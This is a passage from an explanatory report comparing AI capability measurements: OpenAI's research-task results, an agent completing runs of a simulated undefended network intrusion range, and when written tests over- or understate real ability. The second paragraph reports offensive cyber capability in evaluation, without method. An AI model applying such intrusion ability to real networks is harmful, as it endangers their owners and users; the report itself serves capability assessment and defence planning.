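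OpenAI's own statements show a similar contrast. In September, it said it had a system that could carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks "that would take a skilled researcher a few days". In October, its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. These results are compatible because the September statement describes what the system can do on suitable tasks with someone directing it, while the October figure is an average over whatever researchers asked for. The October figure is therefore more useful to a manager planning next month's work.

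Someone defending a computer network should not assume that test scores overstate AI ability. OpenAI's agents failed about three quarters of the time at writing code for the systems that run the company's models, yet GPT-6 Astra completed every uninterrupted run of Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated network without defenders. An intruder knows at once whether an attack has worked, whereas code for a large working system has to satisfy colleagues and fit with thousands of existing parts, and its faults may not appear for weeks.

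Money and determination help much less when attempts are slow or success is hard to recognise. A novice in a laboratory cannot run fifty copies of an experiment overnight, and may not be able to tell which step failed. For work like that, a high score on a written test may overstate even the best result a determined beginner could achieve.
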